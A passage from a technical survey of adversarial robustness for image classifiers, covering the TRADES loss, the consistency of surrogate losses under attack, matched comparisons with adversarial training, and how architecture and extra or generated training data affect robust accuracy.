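The loss that people actually train with departs from this bound in several ways. Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹, replaced φ with a loss for many classes, and moved λ outside it as a weight β = 1/λ. In its usual form, the loss for one picture is

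$$-\log p(y\mid x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. Raghunathan and colleagues swap its two arguments, which Zhang and colleagues also allow.

Suppose a two-class network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 after the worst attack. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and the divergence is

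$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226$$

With β = 6, the total is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 = 1.46. A second network that gives 0.6 both before and after the attack has no divergence to pay for:

| Probability of the right label | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 clean, 0.6 attacked | 0.33 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 clean, 0.6 attacked | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

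The adversarial training loss is the same for both networks, since it depends only on the attacked picture. The TRADES loss is lower for the first network at β = 1 and for the second at β = 6. With a large β, a network can thus reduce its loss by being less confident on clean pictures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6%.

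The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures. For the same reason, it is zero when a network confidently gives the same wrong answer before and after the attack, and only the first term corrects that mistake.

### What the bound guarantees

The inequality holds for every score function and every data distribution. If the right-hand side is small, the robust error must be close to the lowest possible natural error. Zhang and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that some distribution and some classifier come arbitrarily close to equality, but the inequality may still be loose on photographs.

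Their own test of tightness used 1s and 3s from MNIST. With λ = 2, robust accuracy was 99.43%, and the two sides of the inequality differed by 0.0067. The robust error was only 0.0057, so the bound was more than twice the quantity it bounded, though they call such differences very small. Both sides are close to zero on an easy task, so the difference between them would be small even if the bound were loose.

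The guarantee also requires the exact inner maximum, but training only approximates it with PGD. Suppose PGD finds a change that lowers the probability in the example to 0.6 but misses another that lowers it to 0.3. The true divergence is 0.794, so the loss at β = 6 should be 4.87. Training uses 1.46 instead, as if the picture were safe, although an attacker can flip its label. The computed loss is then no longer an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as a heuristic. PGD also has to start from a small random shift, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean picture, where its gradient is zero.

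Maximizing the loss approximately is still far better than not maximizing it at all. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network by an older method that uses random Gaussian noise in place of the attack. The network reached 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy.

Penalties on the outputs alone look no more promising. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found that the top raw class score and its lead over the second were smaller in robust networks than in ordinary ones. They then trained new networks to copy a robust network's scores on clean pictures, and found that slight changes to those target scores could weaken or remove the new networks' robustness. They concluded that a simple penalty on scores is unlikely to be enough to make a network robust.

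### Losses that can mislead under attack

Minimizing a worst-case surrogate loss that upper-bounds the robust error may not minimize the robust error itself, even if the minimization is perfect and data is unlimited. A surrogate is called consistent if minimizing it this way does minimize the error of interest. Without an attacker, most common losses are consistent. In that setting, a convex loss, whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The hinge loss and the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) both meet this condition.

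*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution under attack. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a short version of the counterexample. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point to any other. The best classifiers give every input the same label, for a robust error of 50%. A classifier that assigns a score of +0.01 to the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always reach the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case hinge loss is 1.01, almost the minimum of 1. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

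The trouble comes from inputs whose label is a coin flip. A convex loss is content with a score near zero there, which is exactly where an attacker can change the sign. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is consistent under attack if and only if some score α makes

$$\tfrac12\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\phi(-\alpha) < \phi(0)$$

so that committing to either label is cheaper than staying undecided. The hinge loss fails, because the left side is never below 1. The ordinary sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^α), fails too, since its left side is always exactly 0.5. Shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) raises φ(0) to 0.73, while a very large score brings the left side down to 0.5, so the shifted version passes.

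Some of the work that led to this result contained mistakes. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) studied calibration, a weaker property that considers one input at a time, and proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack. In an illustration with an attack budget of 0.1, the best linear classifier under a hinge loss left 10.4% of examples within the attacker's reach, compared with 1.2% under a calibrated nonconvex loss.

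Bao and colleagues also stated that calibration implies consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gave a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a rewritten version of their paper. Calibration considers each input separately, but under attack the loss at one input depends on the scores at nearby inputs, so calibration alone does not guarantee consistency. Awasthi and colleagues extended the negative result to networks with one hidden layer, using the worst-case convex losses common in practice. A follow-up, *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), showed that convex losses fail even a weaker form of calibration.

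Awasthi and colleagues concluded that no continuous surrogate loss is consistent without assumptions about the data. Meunier and colleagues objected to that work's definition of error, which counts a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels and makes convex losses inconsistent even without an attack. Frank and Niles-Weed used the other convention, where zero counts as one of the two labels, and proved that some continuous losses, including the shifted sigmoid, are consistent.

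This probably shouldn't worry someone training on photographs much. The counterexample is an odd distribution, and Meunier and colleagues proved that the usual losses are consistent whenever some classifier has zero robust error. Such a classifier exists if the classes lie more than 2ε apart, as Yang and colleagues measured in their image datasets, subject to the earlier reservations about finite samples.

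*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for overlapping classes whose data have a density, a convex loss is consistent if and only if the most robust classifier is essentially unique. Two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with equal variance and means of −1 and +1 meet this condition for ε below 1. Some other distributions violate it for every ε, and nobody has a general test for high dimensions. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) adds bounds on how fast the robust error falls as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, and some of these bounds cover convex losses.

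The loss also bounds the robust error without any theory of consistency. When a network misclassifies a picture, it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 therefore implies a robust error of at most about 10%. If the surrogate were misleading, the network would make many robust errors on the training pictures despite a low loss. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues made few such errors, but it had a large robust generalization gap, which a consistent loss would not by itself close.

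### Changing the attacker's goal or the definition of error

With more than two classes, the attacker's objective can also be wrong. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that in standard adversarial training the attacker raises the same surrogate loss that the network lowers. This surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so it is reasonable for the network to lower it, but the attacker can raise it without raising the error itself.

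An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can miss a change that would fool the network. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible changes to a picture. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.20 and each of the others about 0.09. The second gives the right label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.50. The cross-entropy is 1.61 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so the attacker picks the first, which the network still classifies correctly, instead of the second, which it gets wrong. With two classes this can't happen, because the loss rises whenever the right label's lead falls.

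Robey and colleagues give the attacker and the network different objectives. The attacker looks for the change to the input that puts some wrong class furthest ahead of the right one, and the network then minimizes the ordinary surrogate loss on the changed input. The researchers prove that this formulation preserves the link to the true robust error, which breaks when both objectives use the surrogate loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents the resulting training algorithm, BETA, as free of heuristics.

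On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, but without robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training. If the attacker's objective had been the main limit on adversarial training, correcting it should have clearly raised robust accuracy. Avoiding the decline is useful, but early stopping already recovers most of the lost accuracy.

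A more radical proposal is to change what counts as a robust error. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the motivation. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has an error of 50% with or without the attack, so it counts as more robust.

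Pang, Lin and colleagues argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that part of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from the usual definition of robust error, which compares the output on the changed input with the label of the original. Their definition compares it with the correct label probabilities at the changed input, so a classifier that gives the correct probabilities everywhere has no error. Those probabilities are unknown in practice, but the original input's probabilities can be used instead. If the loss uses a true distance rather than the KL divergence, the triangle inequality limits the resulting error to an amount that does not depend on the network.

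The redefinition removes the conflict in the stripes completely, but in photographs the two definitions nearly always give the same correct label, because a change of 8/255 does not turn a cat into a dog. The definitions can differ only through smaller shifts in probability, for instance if blurring makes a picture slightly less likely to show a cat.

### TRADES and adversarial training under matched settings

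The 9.6-point lead in the original TRADES paper mixed several causes. TRADES stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped, before robust overfitting could set in, while Mądry and colleagues trained for the full 200 epochs. When Rice and colleagues later gave adversarial training early stopping as well, it seemed to catch up. But their settings differed from those of TRADES in three other ways, as Pang and colleagues found in the code:

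| Setting | TRADES | Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Random start of the attack | Gaussian | Uniform |
| Batch normalization during attacks | Running averages | Current batch |

Pang and colleagues put the effect of such differences at about five points of robust accuracy. They then retrained both methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. WRN-34-20 is a version of WRN-34-10 with twice the width, and each pair of accuracies gives clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second:

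| Network | Weight decay | Batch normalization | Adversarial training | TRADES | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | Current batch | 82.52 / 48.51 | 80.23 / 48.96 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | Running averages | 83.48 / 48.75 | 81.45 / 49.06 | +0.3 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | Current batch | 86.14 / 48.72 | 84.50 / 50.94 | +2.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Current batch | 86.07 / 52.19 | 84.04 / 53.83 | +1.6 |
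| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Running averages | 87.38 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 53.80 | +1.9 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Current batch | 86.97 / 53.26 | 85.87 / 54.22 | +1.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Running averages | 87.62 / 53.14 | 86.43 / 54.39 | +1.3 |

In every row, TRADES has higher accuracy than adversarial training under AutoAttack but lower accuracy on clean images. Comparing the methods under mismatched settings could have led to very different conclusions. On WRN-34-10, TRADES with its original weight decay and batch normalization reached 51.54%, 0.7 points below adversarial training with the settings of Rice and colleagues. The best TRADES run, however, was 5.1 points ahead of adversarial training with the smaller weight decay.

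The gain on the two larger networks is too big to be chance, given how little TRADES varied between seeds. The gain on ResNet-18 is small and might disappear with repeated runs. The matching may also be incomplete, since Pang and colleagues apparently left the random start of the attack different.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining gain is an improvement or only a different compromise. Raising β also increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, and on ResNet-18 TRADES loses two points of clean accuracy while gaining less than half a point of robustness. The evidence for an improvement is stronger on WRN-34-10. Both methods can use either form of batch normalization, so one can compare TRADES using running averages with adversarial training using the current batch. In that comparison, TRADES is 1.6 points more robust and only 0.6 points less accurate on clean images. A proper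 test would vary β and compare the two methods at equal clean accuracy.

Retraining TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 erased the apparent gains of some later methods. The original TRADES network scored 53.08% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031. Self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the training labels with the network's own predictions, scored 53.34% on the same architecture, but the retrained TRADES averaged 54.28%. Self-adaptive training already used a weight decay of 0.0005, so the smaller value had held back only TRADES. The method that stops the training attack early scored 53.51% at ε = 8/255, below the retrained TRADES average of 53.94% over five seeds, but it used a weight decay of 0.0002 and might also improve with the larger value.

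## Experiments on network architecture

Changing a network's architecture can affect robustness more than switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Shihua Huang, Zhichao Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and concluded that architecture can matter at least as much as the training method. The effect of architecture is hard to isolate because a new architecture usually also changes the number of parameters, the amount of computation and how well a given training recipe suits the network.

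The ResNets and WRNs in the experiments on settings and losses are convolutional networks. They slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. The layers form blocks, each of which adds its result to its input, and the blocks form stages. Each new stage typically halves the height and width of the maps. Depth is the number of blocks, and width is the number of channels. WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks each, and the 10 is a widening factor that multiplies the number of channels.

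### Depth and width by stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Yisen Wang and colleagues (2021) built 125 variants of WRN-34-10 by giving each of its three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. They trained the networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked them with twenty-step PGD. Size predicted robustness poorly, as some networks with about 20 million parameters beat networks with more than 80 million, and robustness varied by up to six points among networks of about 20 million. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

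They then changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Cutting the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 worked about as well as removing blocks from it. Deleting the stage altogether lowered robustness by two points.

The best of the 125 networks probably leads partly by luck, so testing the rule on new networks is more informative. WRN-34-R, with widening factors of 20, 20 and 8, has about as many parameters as the uniform WRN-34-12 (68 million against 66 million). Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.9 points higher with adversarial training, 1.6 points higher with TRADES and 0.6 points higher with 500,000 extra images. Shihua Huang and colleagues repeated the TRADES comparison over three seeds and found a lead of 1.3 points, with standard deviations below 0.1, so chance does not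 explain it.

Extra computation might explain why WRN-34-R is more robust than WRN-34-12, since it performs 19.1 billion operations per image, twice as many as WRN-34-12. A CIFAR-10 network applies each filter at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions in the first stage but only 8 × 8 = 64 in the last, so moving a parameter from the last stage to the first multiplies the computation it requires by 16 without changing the parameter count.

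Shihua Huang and colleagues instead compared networks at equal computation. They trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths. The best ones again had less capacity in the last stage, with blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1. Deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, up to a point. Applying these rules gained about two points over standard WRNs with the same computation.

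The pattern also appears on ImageNet. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023) varied the depth of ResNet-50's four stages and got the best result with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong et al., 2021) found instead that a deeper last stage helps. But its networks had ordinary training, which leaves almost no robustness at the usual ε, so the two results need not conflict.

### Does a smaller Lipschitz constant explain it?

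Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed that extra width and depth have two opposing effects. They give the network more capacity to fit attacked pictures, but they also let a small change in the input grow as it passes through the layers. For a network with random Gaussian weights, they proved that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

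where hⱼ is the number of units in layer j and σⱼ the standard deviation of its weights. If every layer doubles in width and σ stays the same, each factor grows by √2, so the bound for ten layers grows 32-fold.

But common ways of setting the initial weights make σ proportional to 1/√h, which cancels the effect of width in the bound. The theorem is also about random weights, and training may produce very different ones.

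The measurements on trained networks are more useful. Hanxun Huang and colleagues estimated the constant in the same way as Yang and colleagues. Narrowing the last stage lowered the constant and made predictions more stable, as the explanation requires. Narrowing the second stage also lowered the constant for the whole network but did not improve robustness. A smaller constant is therefore not enough to improve robustness, and it doesn't explain why the last stage is the right place to reduce capacity. Hanxun Huang and colleagues conjecture that the last stage has more influence because it is closer to the output.

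### Blocks and combinations of changes

Shihua Huang and colleagues tested several block designs with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The basic block in a WRN has two 3 × 3 convolutions. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels, applies a 3 × 3 convolution and then restores the original number. They split this middle convolution into parallel groups, then arranged convolutions in a hierarchy. Finally, they added squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel by a factor computed from all the channels, with an extra connection that bypasses the rescaling. They kept each network at roughly 265 million parameters and 39 billion operations.

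| Block | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Bottleneck | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| With parallel groups | 57.5% | 31.6% |
| With hierarchical convolutions as well | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| With squeeze-and-excitation and bypass as well | 60.5% | 33.9% |

Without the bypass, squeeze-and-excitation lowered robustness. Shihua Huang and colleagues suspect that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. The bypass helped, which fits this explanation without confirming it. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that squeeze-and-excitation helps even without a bypass, so the effect seems to depend on the dataset, the training or the module's position in the block.

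The complete design, RobustResNet, combines these blocks with the scaling rules. Trained with TRADES and a weight decay of 0.0002, its smallest version reached 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 51.66% for a WRN-28-10 trained the same way and using about the same computation. With TRADES and a weight decay of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 53.83%, 0.6 points below RobustResNet. RobustResNet might also improve with more weight decay, but its published lead over WRNs is partly due to a low weight decay that is known to make WRNs less robust.

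Peng and colleagues changed ResNet-50 one component at a time on ImageNet, keeping most variants at about 26 million parameters. To save time, they used single-step adversarial training for 15 epochs and tested with ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255.

| Change | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 57.4% | 33.3% |
| Later reduction of resolution | 57.1% | 33.1% |
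| Squeeze-and-excitation | 57.8% | 32.6% |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 58.2% | 34.1% |
| 7 × 7 filters, which triple the parameters | 59.7% | 34.7% |
| Filters with gaps between their inputs | 53.0% | 28.4% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that filters with gaps hurt robustness because each output depends on a larger area, which an attacker can exploit. But 7 × 7 filters also cover a larger area, and they helped. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the added parameters, which is plausible, but the area explanation still lacks a direct test.

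Combining changes to the architecture gained less than the sum of their separate gains. The seven changes in the final small network, RobArch-S, gained a total of 15.9 points when tested separately, but only 9.5 together. Three changes to width gained 0.8 to 1.7 points each, but only 0.6 when combined. An ablation on one starting network is therefore weak evidence of how much the same component would add to another. After full adversarial training, RobArch-S still reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for a ResNet-50 trained in the same way.

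### Smooth activations

After each convolution, a network applies an activation function to every value. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape but bend gradually. Adversarial training uses slopes to compute each step of its attack, and a slope that can jump is a poor predictor of the function's behavior a short distance away. Smooth activations should therefore give stronger training attacks and more useful parameter updates.

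Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, found that replacing ReLU with GELU in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised its AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet from 26.41% to 35.51%. Their ReLU baseline was weak, though, perhaps because they trained with a single attack step. The ReLU network in Peng and colleagues' comparison is nearly as robust as Bai and colleagues' GELU network, at 34.96%, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower.

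Shihua Huang and colleagues chose the best weight decay for each activation separately and found that smooth activations mostly failed to beat ReLU under their basic training recipe. With 400 epochs and weight averaging, SiLU beat ReLU. If better gradients fully explained the advantage of smooth activations, that advantage should not depend so much on the recipe. These experiments compare the accuracy of trained networks, so they support the gradient explanation only indirectly.

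*MeanSparse* (2024) changes what enters the activation functions of a network that has already finished adversarial training. For each channel, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set and replaces values close to the mean:

$$z \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and α = 0.25, all values from 0.45 to 0.55 become 0.5, so an attacker who changes a value from 0.48 to 0.53 has no effect. The idea is that such small variations carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them. The paper reports better robustness without a loss of clean accuracy.

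This comparison is cleaner than most because the weights are the same before and after, so differences in training cannot explain the result. But the slope is zero inside the blocked range, which can also hinder gradient-based attacks, so attacks that don't use gradients, such as the one in AutoAttack, are especially important here. An attacker can also make a value just outside the range jump by pushing it in, for example from 0.56 to 0.50.

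### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through attention layers, which can combine information from any of the patches. Several early papers reported that transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks. *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* attributed this to transformers' greater reliance on low frequencies, meaning broad shapes more than fine texture.

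Bai and colleagues objected that such comparisons matched a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a transformer with 86 million, and that the two models were trained on different data with different augmentation. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters and nearly the same clean accuracy after ordinary training. At ε = 0.001, accuracy under attack was 22.1% for the transformer and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At ε = 4/255 both scored zero, so the transformer's lead was against attacks far weaker than the usual ones.

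Tang and colleagues also ranked transformers first among 49 ordinarily trained networks. But the order of individual networks depended on ε. DeiT beat ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at ε = 0.5/255 and lost to it at 2/255.

Bai and colleagues obtained the following results with adversarial training on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The convolutional recipe uses SGD and light augmentation, and the transformer recipe uses AdamW and heavy augmentation.

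| Network | Activation | Recipe | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Convolutional | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | Convolutional | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | Transformer | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | Convolutional | 59.9% | 31.9% | not given |

With the same activation, the two networks were equally robust. The researchers still used different training recipes, because each network trained poorly with the other's. ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with heavy augmentation. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of PGD accuracy with the convolutional recipe. With its own recipe, it collapsed to about 4% until the researchers introduced the augmentation gradually over ten epochs. A fair comparison can therefore use one recipe for both networks, which favours the network it was made for, or tune a recipe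 for each, which makes the result depend on the tuning.

Augmentation alone can make one architecture look more robust than another. Under an attack that pastes textured patches over at most 10% of the picture, the ordinarily trained DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. ResNet-50 rose to 52.4% when Bai and colleagues trained it with two of DeiT-S's augmentations, one of which pastes pieces of one training picture into another.

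*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trains every network with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe to isolate the effect of architecture. But DeiT's designers developed that recipe for a transformer, so it may favor transformers over CNNs. The paper tests robustness to unusual images, not attacks, but the same problem arises when comparing architectures under attack.

### Attacks that were not part of training

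Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and tested them with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Convolutional networks did better against the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, while most transformers did better against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The architectures included PVTv2, a transformer that works in stages like a ResNet, and CoAtNet, which mixes convolution and attention. The researchers varied how many of CoAtNet's four stages use attention.

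| Network | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| ViT | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% |
| PVTv2, 4 × 4 patches | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% |
| PVTv2, 1 × 1 patches | 46.6% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| CoAtNet, attention in three stages | 37.3% | 32.0% | 40.2% |
| CoAtNet, convolution only | 35.6% | 29.0% | 38.7% |

Liu and colleagues credit the attention layers, whose weights they found to be sparser, meaning that more of them are close to zero. Their argument starts from a bound for linear classifiers in which the term for robustness contains the factor d^(1−1/p) when the p-norm of the weights is limited. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so the factor is about 55 for p = 2 and 1 for p = 1. The 1-norm of the weights can itself be up to about 55 times their 2-norm, so the bound with p = 1 is better only if the weights are sparse.

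Their own experiments give this explanation limited support. A penalty that made ResNet's weights sparser raised its accuracy under the worst of the attacks by only about two points, while the gap to some transformers was 10 to 20 points. CoAtNet without attention was still much more accurate than ResNet under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Patch size mattered much more. PVTv2 with 1 × 1 patches kept its attention layers, but its results were closer to ResNet's.

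The settings could also have biased the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained every network with AdamW, which made a ResNet-18 less robust in a test by Pang and colleagues. Model sizes ranged from 0.7 million to 56 million parameters, although three pairs of similar size showed the same pattern. Matching parameter counts is also a weak control for transformers. Shrinking ViT's patches from 8 × 8 to 2 × 2 pixels divides a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches instead of 16, which greatly increases the computation but barely changes the number of parameters.

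### Stems and pretraining

A network's stem determines how it first processes the image. A standard transformer uses a patch stem, which converts each patch of the image separately in one step. A convolutional stem uses several small, overlapping convolutions and reduces the resolution gradually. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared the two stems on ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers.

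In a basic setup with ε = 4/255 and 50 epochs of training from random initialization, the convolutional stem raised accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack by 2.6 points for ViT-S and 0.5 for ConvNeXt-T. It helped much more against attacks not used in training, raising ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% under ℓ1 attacks.

Singh and colleagues tried this stem because others had found that it stabilizes ordinary training. That may explain why ℓ∞ training goes better, but the gain on other attacks remains unexplained. Liu and colleagues had suggested that small patches reduce robustness to such attacks because they make the network focus on local detail, as convolutions do. If so, a stem made of small convolutions should have reduced it too.

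Singh and colleagues then improved the training in steps. First they started adversarial training from a network with ordinary training on the same ImageNet pictures, then added heavy augmentation, and finally extended training to 300 epochs. With convolutional stems, the ℓ∞ results were:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| With ordinary pretraining | 42.2% | 44.3% |
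| With heavy augmentation as well | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| With 300 epochs as well | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The ranking of the two networks changed twice. Pretraining helped ViT-S about twice as much as ConvNeXt-T, while heavy augmentation helped only ConvNeXt-T. Researchers who stopped after the second step could have concluded that transformers are more robust, and those who stopped after the third could have concluded that they are clearly less robust. In the final setup, ViT-S was ahead by about two points on both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

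*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes 40 networks pretrained by other groups, with 5 to 90 million parameters each, and fine-tunes them adversarially on six small datasets. It scores them on clean images, three kinds of attack and common distortions such as blur. ConvNeXt-base with TRADES came first overall, and a convolutional network was best on every dataset. Convolutional and hybrid networks did better with TRADES than with plain adversarial training, while attention-based ones did about equally well with both, so the choice of loss can favour one family of architectures.

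The result has limited generality. ConvNeXt-base was the only convolutional architecture among the large networks, against three attention-based ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of convolution from that of ConvNeXt's other features. The winning version was also pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet, and the 40 networks differed in pretraining data, labels and method. Networks with adversarial pretraining took the top three places after five epochs of fine-tuning, but the best of these ranked ninth after 50 epochs. Tuning was limited to a fixed amount of computation, so slower networks got fewer trials.

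What attention itself contributes to robustness is not yet settled in theory. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier comparisons between vision transformers and convolutional networks as largely empirical, with no analysis of how attention affects learning under attack.

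## Studies of data, model size and compute

Extra training images raise robust accuracy more than most changes to the architecture, loss or optimizer. Rice and colleagues, for example, found in their overfitting experiments that extra images raised a ResNet-18's best robust accuracy far more than any other remedy. Schmidt and colleagues had already proved that robust learning can need more examples than standard learning, and they suspected that CIFAR-10 is too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

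### Unlabelled and generated images

Carmon and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra images don't need human labels. An ordinary classifier can label them, as in robust self-training. Prach and Lampert note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that these labels should be fairly accurate on images nobody has tampered with. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels perhaps one image in twenty, which does little harm to a robust network that misclassifies nearly half of its test images under attack.

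Early work took the extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced them with images from generative models trained only on the original training set, and closed much of the gap to networks trained with extra real images. Wang and colleagues then used a better generator, a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. Their WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2023, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

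A simple shortage of data doesn't explain this success. A generator trained on only the 50,000 training images has no further information about cats or trucks, though it may usefully fill the space between those images. Part of the benefit probably comes from making memorization harder. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images, sampled at random from a Gaussian, can improve robustness.

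*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) offers another explanation, that generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network can learn a robust boundary instead of fitting hard cases. In its experiments, training on generated images alone led to overfitting and worse results than training on a mixture of real and generated images. However, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million generated images and no real ones, and it reached 71.7%, higher than Wang and colleagues' result. The number of distinct images may explain the difference, since a network trained on each image only once is unlikely to memorize it.

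### Comparing methods with and without extra data

A new method tested with extra images will usually beat an old one tested without them, whatever its merits. Subtracting a fixed bonus for the data doesn't solve the problem, because methods benefit by different amounts. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), added up to 10 million generated images to the training of four network designs that limit how fast the output can change. The table gives their best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

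| Network | Threat model | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 37.4% | 41.8% |
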